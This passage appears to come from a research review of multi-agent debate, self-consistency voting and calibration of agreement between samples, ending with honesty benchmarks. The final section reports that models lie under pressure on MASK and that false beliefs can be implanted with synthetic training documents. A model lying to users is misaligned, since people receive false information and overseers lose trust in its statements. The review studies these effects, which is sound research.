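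The two results differ because they make different assumptions about whether right responses persuade other agents more than wrong ones do. Debate can have an expected gain if they do, but not otherwise. In 2026, three groups tried to build debates in which right responses are more persuasive.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had agents rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. They trained the agents to state high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, and to take the others' confidence into account. If two of the five answers in the earlier example are right and count 1.5 each, while the three wrong ones count 1 each, the agent's chance of being right rises from 40% to (2 + 3) / (5 + 6), or about 45%. If the agents were more confident when wrong, the same method would lower that chance.

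They also sampled extra answers at the start and picked a varied set for the debate. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, though it doesn't make that answer more persuasive. Debate with both changes beat ordinary debate and majority voting across six tests.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained a model to judge other responses better. The model solves a problem several times, then reads two of its own solutions, often with different answers, and earns a reward if its next answer is right. In their theory, an agent adds weight from its own critique as well as from the answers it reads. Suppose the agent in the example adds five units of weight after its critique, with three on the right answer instead of the two its current belief would have put there. Its expected chance of being right becomes (2 + 2 + 3) / 15,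 or about 47%.

The gains shrink with each round because the total weight grows, so the same critique changes it proportionally less. The agents' answers also become more alike, so a vote has less to correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse. The models they trained did better at mathematics both alone and in debate.

Yoa and colleagues use debate only when it seems likely to help. One agent answers alone and consults another only if the token probabilities of its answer suggest that it is unsure. They report accuracy similar to that of a full debate, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer. They also prove a minimum gain in accuracy. If the agent is unsure on 20% of questions, consults an agent with the right answer on half of those, and its accuracy rises by 30 points on that half, the total gain is at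 least 0.2 × 0.5 × 30, or three points. But the proof assumes that reading a right answer helps and that reading only wrong ones does no harm, so it isn't separate evidence that debate works.

### Debate compared with answering again

Agents in a debate get both a second chance to answer and new information. Hao and colleagues separated the two in their study of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro by running three versions of the second round. In one, the five agents were told to reconsider alone. In the other two, they also saw one another's answers, either with or without the reasoning. The table shows the voting results over all 4,900 questions.

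| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.1% | 700 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each agent reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after agents see one another's answers | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Vote after agents see answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone and had the same accuracy. It corrected 107 group answers from the vote after reconsidering alone and made 107 correct ones wrong.

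Individual agents did benefit from full debate, with 45.9% accuracy on the disputed questions compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. The vote didn't improve, possibly because a group gains nothing when an agent adopts an answer that was already going to win.

The experiment also shows that right answers are somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones, at least for this model. The next table compares wrong agents that had at least one right peer with agents that started out right. Hao and colleagues adjusted the rates so that both groups had equal support for their first answers.

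| What the agent saw | Wrong agents that adopted a right answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 33.1% | 24.4% |
| Answers and reasoning | 40.4% | 32.1% |

Reasoning raised both rates by seven to eight points. It made agents more willing to switch but hardly better at choosing when to switch.

Among agents that kept a wrong answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. In a separate test that controlled how many of the four answers shown to an agent were right, accuracy was 5.6% with none right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Agents rarely chose a single right answer over three wrong ones, so the number of peers giving an answer mattered far more than whether it was right.

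### Small models that converge

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten agents over three rounds, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harder versions of GSM8K and MMLU. In the control, each agent revised its answers without seeing the others'. "Agreement" in the table is the agreement share among the ten agents.

| Test and model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone |
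|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Debate was never more accurate, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The two differences for Llama could be due to chance. With Qwen and Llama, agreement rose by 8 to 21 points while accuracy stayed the same or fell. Anyone judging these teams by their agreement would have trusted the less accurate procedure more.

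In another control, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard in this condition, compared with 58.8% when agents read each other's work on the same problem. Some of the unrelated text may have contained useful arithmetic, but the result still weakens the case for debate.

Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is harder to interpret. Its agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time after reading the others' work. But they could write only 350 tokens per turn, and in pilot runs on the other test, many of its responses under that limit didn't follow the required format.

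As with reconsidering alone, the net effect depends on how many answers start out right. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and changed 12.9% of their right answers to wrong ones, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call a constructive pattern. But if about 60% of answers start out right, the gains and losses roughly cancel, at nearly 8% of all answers each.

### When an agent changes its mind

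Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether the reasoning an agent writes before switching answers, which may look like a careful check of the other agents' arguments, leads to the switch. They took cases in which an agent had changed its answer, went back to the moment after it had read the other responses, and forced it to answer before it wrote any reasoning. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the one the agent gave after reasoning.

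| Model | Changes in debate | Changes when reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In a debate, about half to two thirds of the changes were predictable before the agent had written anything. The written reasoning in these cases mostly supported a choice the agent was already likely to make, so it is weak evidence of a separate check.

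An agent that chooses early may still have chosen carefully, because it could have recognised a good argument while reading it. With Qwen, another agent's reasoning without its final line moved the choice more than twice as much as the final answer alone. But reasoning often reveals its conclusion before the last line, so this result doesn't show that the agent assessed the argument.

All three models also shifted towards another agent's response when the researchers labelled it as the model's own earlier response, without changing the text. This shift was about 40 times as large as the effect of moving the response to a different place in the prompt. The result is consistent with the anchoring that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3.

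### Three agents, one independent vote

Batra and colleagues then measured how debate affected groups of three agents. After three rounds, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for Qwen and Gemma, and half a point more accurate for Llama, which could be chance. But all three agents in a group gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

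They also ran twelve-round debates. By the end, 94% to 99% of groups that started with a disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose agents reconsidered alone.

For three agents, the formula for dependent samples gives the equivalent number of independent voters as 3 / (1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is. On the disputed questions, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, so r was at least 0.9. Three agents that reconsidered alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

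This number measures how often the agents are right or wrong together, not how often they are right. A group that counts as one voter could still be right more often than any of its agents was at the start. But its second and third matching answers add almost no evidence to the first.

When a group started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A user who sees only the last round can't tell such a group from one in which all three agents reached the answer separately. Keeping the first answers would preserve that information without further sampling.

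### Stopping when everyone agrees

Many debate systems stop once all the agents agree, and treat the shared answer as final. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that answer is wrong. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) debated questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects for four rounds.

Using different models as agents didn't prevent shared errors. The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions, and on 469 of those (23.9%) they all came to agree on a wrong answer. That rate was 12% in mathematics and 35% in law. If we include questions on which the agents agreed from the start, 586 of 4,020 unanimous answers (about 15%) were wrong.

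The rule by Hu and colleagues waits until the results stop changing. That wouldn't solve this problem, because in their tests the panels that were wrong were as settled as the panels that were right.

Wang and colleagues instead decide after the debate whether to act on its result or pass the question to a person. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and a method called conformal prediction turns these into a set of plausible answers:

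1. Average the agents' probabilities for each option.
2. On a set of questions with known answers, compute a score for each question: one minus the probability given to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and find the one that about 95% of them do not exceed. With 99 questions, this is the 95th smallest.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is no higher than this threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person.

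Suppose the threshold is 0.9, so an option needs a probability of at least 10% to stay in the set. Suppose also that all three agents choose B, but their average probabilities are 85% for B, 12% for C and 3% for D. The set then contains B and C, and the question goes to a person despite the unanimous vote.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling within the first 95, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

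The 95% is an average over all questions, whatever the size of their answer sets, so an answer that is the only one in its set may be right more or less often than that.

### Conformal sets and simple thresholds

After the last round, the sets contained more than one option for 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues compared this with simpler rules that flag an answer when its average probability is too low or the entropy of the probabilities is too high. The last column can be calculated from their counts.

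| Rule | Wrong unanimous answers flagged | Right ones flagged | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% | 4.3% |
| Probability below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% | 4.6% |
| Probability below a tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% | 5.0% |
| Entropy above a tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% | 5.0% |

All four checks cut the error rate by about two thirds. The fixed 95% threshold did nearly as well as the conformal sets and sent fewer correct answers to a person for review. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the agents' probabilities rather than only their votes. The conformal sets add a guarantee and a short list of options for the reviewer.

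The 81.9% is also an average over very different subjects. In law, an option needed a probability of only 0.3% to stay in the set, and the average set contained about seven of the ten options. The method flagged 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers in law but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it did little to separate them. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers.

The guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance. A system that acts as soon as one option remains has several chances to drop the right answer. With a 5% risk in each of four rounds, the total risk could in principle reach 20%. Wang and colleagues therefore make no guarantee for this stopping rule and only report how it performed.

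Answers that the conformal rule accepted before the last round were right 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 68% to 95% when debate stopped at the first unanimous answer. The largest gap was in law, at 90% against 68%, but the rule had accepted only about 30 of the 551 law questions by then. The higher accuracy came from being more selective about which answers to use, not from better reasoning in the debate.

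### Agreement that lasts

A group might also be more trustworthy if it still agrees after further debate. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Completing Missing Annotation* on a narrower task, deciding whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. Two copies of Llama 3.3-70B start from opposite positions on whether the passage is relevant, then criticise each other's arguments for up to two rounds. If they agree, the system accepts their label. Otherwise, a person decides.

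Agreement is more informative here than in an ordinary debate because the agents are assigned opposing positions, so at least one has to give up its position for them to agree. The system sent 3.5% of cases to people. Its accuracy on the rest, averaged over relevant and irrelevant passages, was 95.2%, compared with 73.9% for a single model that labelled every case. Another method, which used one model's confidence to choose the same share of cases to send to people, reached 82.1%.

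The researchers had the agents continue to a fifth round in 651 cases where they had agreed in the first, to see whether the agreement would last.

| Round | Cases still in agreement | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 651 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 628 (96.5%) | 3.9% |
| 3 | 626 (96.2%) | 5.0% |
| 4 | 626 (96.2%) | 5.1% |
| 5 | 625 (96.0%) | 5.1% |

These agents reached stable agreement, and about 95% of their shared labels were right. But the labels they still agreed on after five rounds were no more accurate than those from the first round. The second round corrected a few mistakes, which Ban and colleagues found were fairly easy to spot once an agent had seen the opposing argument. In later rounds, the agents tended to label the remaining doubtful cases "irrelevant", often wrongly, and the error rate returned to its starting level.

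## Whether the share of agreeing samples works as a probability

An answer given by 80% of a model's samples can be treated as 80% likely to be right only if the agreement share is well calibrated, and voting does not guarantee that it is. In the earlier example with ten scattered wrong answers, the share was too low: the right answer had only 30% of the samples, but a 40-sample vote was right about 97% of the time. The share is too high in a self-consistent error, where every sample gives the same wrong answer.

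The share also changes with the temperature. In the earlier example with three tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the probability of the most likely token from 60% to 78%. If those tokens were option letters, the agreement share would rise by 18 points even though the model had not changed.

### Three scores from the same samples

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three ways of turning a set of samples into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

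- **Agreement** is the share of the most common answer, p₁.
- **Entropy** is 1 − H / ln m, where H is the entropy of the answers and m is the number of different answers.
- **Gap** is the lead of the most common answer over the second, p₁ − p₂.

In a later version of the paper, Lyu and colleagues give an example with ten possible answers. In one case the top two answers have 50% and 49%, and the other eight share the last 1%. In the other case the top answer again has 50%, but the remaining nine are equally common. The formulas give these scores:

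| | Two close rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 50% | 50% |
| Second answer | 49% | 5.6% |
| Agreement score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy score | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Gap score | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The agreement share is the same in both cases. The close rivals score better on entropy because nearly all the samples fall on two answers, but the clear leader scores better on the gap. If a model's wrong answers scatter, the clear leader is more likely to be right, so the gap gives the better ranking.

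The gap is also a natural measure of whether a vote is stable. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) uses it to test, at the 5% significance level, whether the current winner would still win with unlimited samples. The winner is accepted if the gap is at least 1.16/√N for N samples. The paper calls the winner under unlimited sampling "the true answer", but the test can't show that this answer is correct. The threshold is also too low for close votes, because its formula treats the two answers' counts as independent. When both answers are near 50%, the 5% level requires a gap of about 1.64/√N. For 50 samples, that is 23 points instead of 16.

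### Early results

Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question on nine sets of reasoning questions. They evaluated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. With GPT-4, the average Brier score was between 0.114 and 0.119 for the three confidence scores, compared with 0.181 when the model wrote its confidence as a percentage.

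The subject of the questions affected calibration much more than the choice of score did. Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement share had an expected calibration error of 0.064 on mathematical word problems and 0.454 on questions about family relationships. An 80% share from GPT-4 could therefore be close to the true probability in one subject and far too high in another.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test made up of short factual questions. The company asked its models each question 100 times. For every model, more frequent answers were more often right. With o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly equaled its accuracy. The models consistently overstated their confidence when they gave it as a percentage.

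### Ding's audit

Ding's study, published in July 2026, is the largest test of the agreement share as a confidence score. The 53 people on his course collected 265,000 samples in sets of 50, using 394 questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Each person compared two setups on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano against GPT-4.1 mini, mini against the full GPT-4.1, or mini with and without step-by-step reasoning.

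Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the vote was correct. It was positive in all twelve combinations of setup and test, from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. These figures slightly understate the relationship because a vote can only be right or wrong. If half the votes are right and every share is different, the correlation is only 0.87 even when every correct vote has a higher share than every wrong one. Even so, 0.20 is weak, and GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the lowest correlation on both tests.

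The results on GPQA-Diamond show how far the share was from a probability:

| Model | Average agreement | Votes correct | Calibration error | Votes wrong when agreement is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.30 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

For each model, the calibration error is almost exactly the average agreement minus the accuracy. For GPT-4.1, that is 0.89 − 0.48 = 0.41. The two match because the models were overconfident, with the share of agreeing samples higher than the accuracy at nearly every level of agreement.

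GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its votes, and 48% of those votes were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). These figures imply that about 65% of its other votes were wrong. High agreement was therefore weak evidence that an answer was correct, and a system that accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would have been wrong almost half the time.

Step-by-step reasoning made mini better calibrated because it brought accuracy closer to the share of agreeing samples, which barely changed. Among the people who tried both prompts, accuracy rose from 52% without the reasoning to 58% with it, while average agreement went from 80% to 79%.

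### Checks on the audit

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. If a model always picks the third option when guessing, all 50 samples match. Shuffling the options before each sample would cut its agreement share from 100% to about 25%. In the shuffling test by Ding described earlier, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's votes fell from 50% to 29%, and that of GPT-4.1's votes fell from 46% to 39%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever its content. The accuracy figures have wide margins of error, but they fit the earlier finding that many votes changed with the order.

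The main data also came from varied prompts and unrecorded model versions, as mentioned earlier, and people on the course may have shared code. Ding therefore repeated the comparison in May 2026 with one prompt, known versions and 20 samples for each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than mini's did, by 89% to 82%, although both models were right on 48% of the questions. The calibration errors were 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for mini, but this difference could be chance. The finding that both models are overconfident is therefore well supported, while the claim that GPT-4.1 is worse calibrated than mini is less certain.

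A few GPQA-Diamond questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which would make the models look more overconfident than they are.

GPT-4.1 is an old model without extended reasoning. Ding also ran a small test of three newer models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 94%, but only 58% of its votes were correct, and its calibration error was 0.35. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% of votes were correct and the calibration error was 0.24. Its rank correlation was 0.74, higher than any in the main study. The gap in accuracy between these models amounts to only two questions. Ding couldn't control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, so these results aren't directly comparable with the main ones.

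### Ranking answers and giving probabilities

As noted earlier, a score can rank answers well without giving correct probabilities. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It has an agreement share of 90% on 100 of them and is right on 60, and a share of 70% on the other 100 and is right on 20. Here are three scores for the same answers:

| Score | First 100 questions | Other 100 questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
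|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | 90% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Observed accuracy of each group | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Overall accuracy for every answer | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.50 |

The agreement share is badly calibrated, but it ranks the answers exactly as well as the corrected score does. Assigning every answer a probability of 40% is perfectly calibrated on this set, but doesn't help decide which answers to check.

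In Ding's test of GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions, a score that averaged the rankings from several confidence signals had a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone. Their rank correlations were about the same, at 0.30 for the averaged score and 0.31 for agreement. The better calibration was probably a coincidence, because averaged ranks always centre on the middle of the scale and the model happened to be right about half the time.

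Some uses need only a ranking or a clear leader. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer of Ding's samples without making more errors. A cascade that routed questions between models gained less, scoring 30% to 36% depending on its settings, compared with 30% to 34% for random routing. (The figures of 30.36% and 30.34% given earlier were misreadings of these ranges.) But someone deciding whether an answer is safe to act on needs the probability itself.

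### When the share does match accuracy

The agreement share often works well as a probability for base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared base models with models that companies had trained further to follow instructions. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the share of the largest group matched how often its answer was right. They call a model that passes this test semantically calibrated.

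Their explanation starts from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a base model, the loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct text. Suppose a model has a 70% share on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The part of its average loss that depends on this share is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If it lowered the share to 60% on all of these questions, this would fall to

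−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

So a model with the wrong confidence can reduce its loss just by changing that confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such remapping of its confidence would lower its loss.

The rest of the argument is less certain. They assume that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. They argue that a remapping is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word, because it has to adjust probabilities from that word on. A model can probably do this when asked for the capital of France, but usually not when the answer takes a long calculation.

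The theory therefore predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but it does not predict this for models that reason first or have had other kinds of training. More than 650 experiments on trivia, factual and mathematics questions supported this prediction. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the further-trained models were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

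Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%, as in the example with scattered errors.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation. They trained small add-ons for base models from the Qwen2.5 family to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. The models that learned this more easily were better calibrated. The theory still has gaps, and it applies only to questions similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text often contains the wrong answer.

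### How further training changes calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained on example replies were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, was much less well calibrated.

The difference may come from what each kind of training rewards. Suppose answer A is right on 70% of a group of similar questions and answer B on the other 30%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. The loss for predicting text is lowest when the model answers A 70% of the time. If training instead rewards right answers, and the model answers A with probability q, its average reward is

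0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 1. The model then answers A every time, so its agreement share is 100% but its accuracy is 70%. Real training is more complicated. The method used for Mistral doesn't reward correctness directly, but it also has no penalty that keeps the probabilities accurate.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B. The Brier score of its agreement share rose from 0.202 for the base model to 0.239 after training on instructions and 0.268 after training on preferences. Agreement was the best of the three measures before this training and the worst after it. Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so calibration may not explain all of these changes.

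A model can stay well calibrated after further training, as o1-preview's results on SimpleQA show. Step-by-step reasoning can raise the accuracy of the vote more than it raises the agreement share, which improves calibration in an overconfident model like GPT-4.1 mini but makes a well-calibrated base model underconfident.

### Recalibrating with known answers

A developer can correct the share by testing the model on questions with known answers. The simplest method is to group the answers by agreement share and replace each share with the accuracy of its group. In the example with 200 questions, a share of 90% becomes 60% and a share of 70% becomes 20%. This is the same kind of remapping as in the theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues, but the developer does it after training.

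This can fix confidence that is generally too high or too low. It requires many questions, because even a group of 100 with 80% answered correctly has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

Recalibration, like a threshold for declining to answer, can't separate answers that have the same share. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 95% of 1,037 practice questions. When they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. Any recalibration must give these errors the same probability as the unanimous right answers. For GPT-4.1 in Ding's data, recalibration would assign a probability of about 52% to all answers with at least 80% agreement. That would be accurate on average, but it is so close to the model's overall accuracy of 48% that it would hardly help anyone choose which answers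 to trust.

A correction based on one kind of question may also fail on another. One based on mathematical word problems would leave GPT-4's share almost unchanged and do little to correct the model's overconfidence on family relationships. In a related case, Althoubi used MATH-500 to learn how to combine six confidence signals, but the combination brought no improvement on the four other tests. A new prompt, temperature or model version can also change the relationship between agreement and accuracy, so developers then need to check the correction again.

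### Stability and newer models

No published study seems to have calibrated stability against correctness in this way. Several, including those by Hao and colleagues and by Mo and colleagues, have measured how often answers that pass one stability test are correct. Calibration would require measuring accuracy at each level of a graded score, such as the number of times out of ten that a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider.

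Rerunning a vote would be a poor basis for such a score, because large votes nearly always return the same winner, right or wrong.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measure agreement with a score based on the entropy of repeated samples. They call it a measure of stability, "not a calibrated probability of correctness". They tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. When the models had no reference material, the score averaged 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient.

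Recent audits of leading models have mostly looked at other kinds of confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't test agreement between samples. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of at least 90. Its average confidence in these answers was 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right.

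No one seems to have published an audit of the agreement share for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is Ding's small test of Claude models. His figure of 48% wrong comes from GPT-4.1 on one difficult test, so it is not a reliable estimate for newer models.

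## Whether a steady answer shows what the model believes

An answer key can show whether a model is correct or well calibrated, but not whether it is honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending someone to accept it as true. A test of honesty therefore has to establish what the model believes, usually from its other answers alone.

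### Stable answers as evidence of belief

People who know a fact tend to give the same answer however they are asked. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, apply this idea to models and compare it to cross-examination. They argue that an answer is more credible if it stays the same when irrelevant parts of the context change.

Their test puts a neutral sentence on the same general topic before a question. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" comes before a word problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They draw 30 samples with the original prompt and 30 with added sentences, then compute

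C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

P and P′ are the distributions of answers without and with the added sentences, and D is a distance between them, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers 74 in 90% of samples and 112 in 10%, and the added sentences change this to 60% and 40%. If D is half the sum of the absolute differences, it is 0.3 and the score is 0.7. Wu and colleagues mainly use a more complicated distance that also works for free text.

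The table gives the AUROC for predicting correct answers, averaged over 16 models.

| Test | Agreement between samples of one prompt | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.823 |

Stability under neutral changes of context predicted correctness slightly better on every test. But this is only indirect evidence about belief, because a model can believe something false. Wu and colleagues found groups of questions that models consistently got wrong, especially in statistics.

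Because the score compares whole distributions, a model that guessed evenly among four options in both settings would score 1 without favouring any answer. A high score therefore doesn't show a belief unless one answer also dominates.

### Steady answers without belief

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe the claim, it may have learned only to produce those words when asked about the sky, or it may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. Asking about the colour again can't distinguish these cases, just as semantic entropy can't detect a falsehood that appears in every sample.

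Questions that depend on a fact indirectly are more useful for testing whether a model believes it than direct questions about it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 invented documents supporting a false fact, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 false facts, the trained models generally used the false fact in such tasks.

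The models also kept most of the false facts when told that their training had included something false, and through four turns of debate with a model that argued against those facts. By these standards, a model that recommends 450 °F is giving an honest but incorrect answer.

Different tests don't always give the same result for the same model. Models that had learned a false fact only from their instructions used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. A model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it isn't obvious which response, if either, shows what the model believes.

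### Neutral answers and answers under pressure

The MASK benchmark uses a narrower definition of belief, which is the answer a model gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples about verifiable facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each example is scored as follows:

1. The model receives a realistic prompt that gives it a reason to make a false statement, such as a request for a misleading press release.
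2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without that pressure. For yes-or-no facts they also ask two indirect questions.
3. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply. If the neutral answers conflict or show that the model doesn't know, the result is "no belief".
4. The software compares the statement under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

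One group of examples skips the neutral questions because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

Suppose a publisher's answer key wrongly gives 80 for the committee question, and the publisher tells its support chatbot to defend the key. A customer then asks how many committees there are.

| Three neutral answers | Reply to the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 112, 112, 112 | 112 | Honest but wrong |
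| 74, 74, 74 | 80 | Dishonest, with a correct belief |
| 74, 112, 74 | 80 | No settled belief, so not a lie |
| 74, 74, 74 | "Please ask your teacher" | Evasive, so not a lie |

The matching answers to neutral prompts identify what the model believes, and the change in its answer under pressure is the evidence of dishonesty. In the third row, the model might have answered 80 without any pressure.

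Three neutral questions are a short test of stability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of samples, with or without pressure. Its three neutral answers would all match 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). In about 21% of those cases, the next answer would differ by chance, and the benchmark would count it as a lie. More neutral questions would remove more of these cases. A control answer without pressure, like the one Huang and Zhang used in their conversations, would show how many remain.

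These are some of the results from early 2025, so they don't describe current models:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten runs | Belief correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

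In the remaining cases, the model was evasive or had no belief. If GPT-4o had a 44.5% chance of lying in each run of every example, it would have lied at least once in ten runs on 99.7% of examples. It actually did so on 63.0%, so its lies were concentrated in particular scenarios.

The smallest model lied least, but that doesn't make it the most honest, because small models pass the consistency checks less often, and a model without a settled belief can't lie under this definition. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but lied more often. The link between computation and lying weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief.

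They also labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. In another check, they used a prompt meant to remove the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that had been clearly honest or dishonest.

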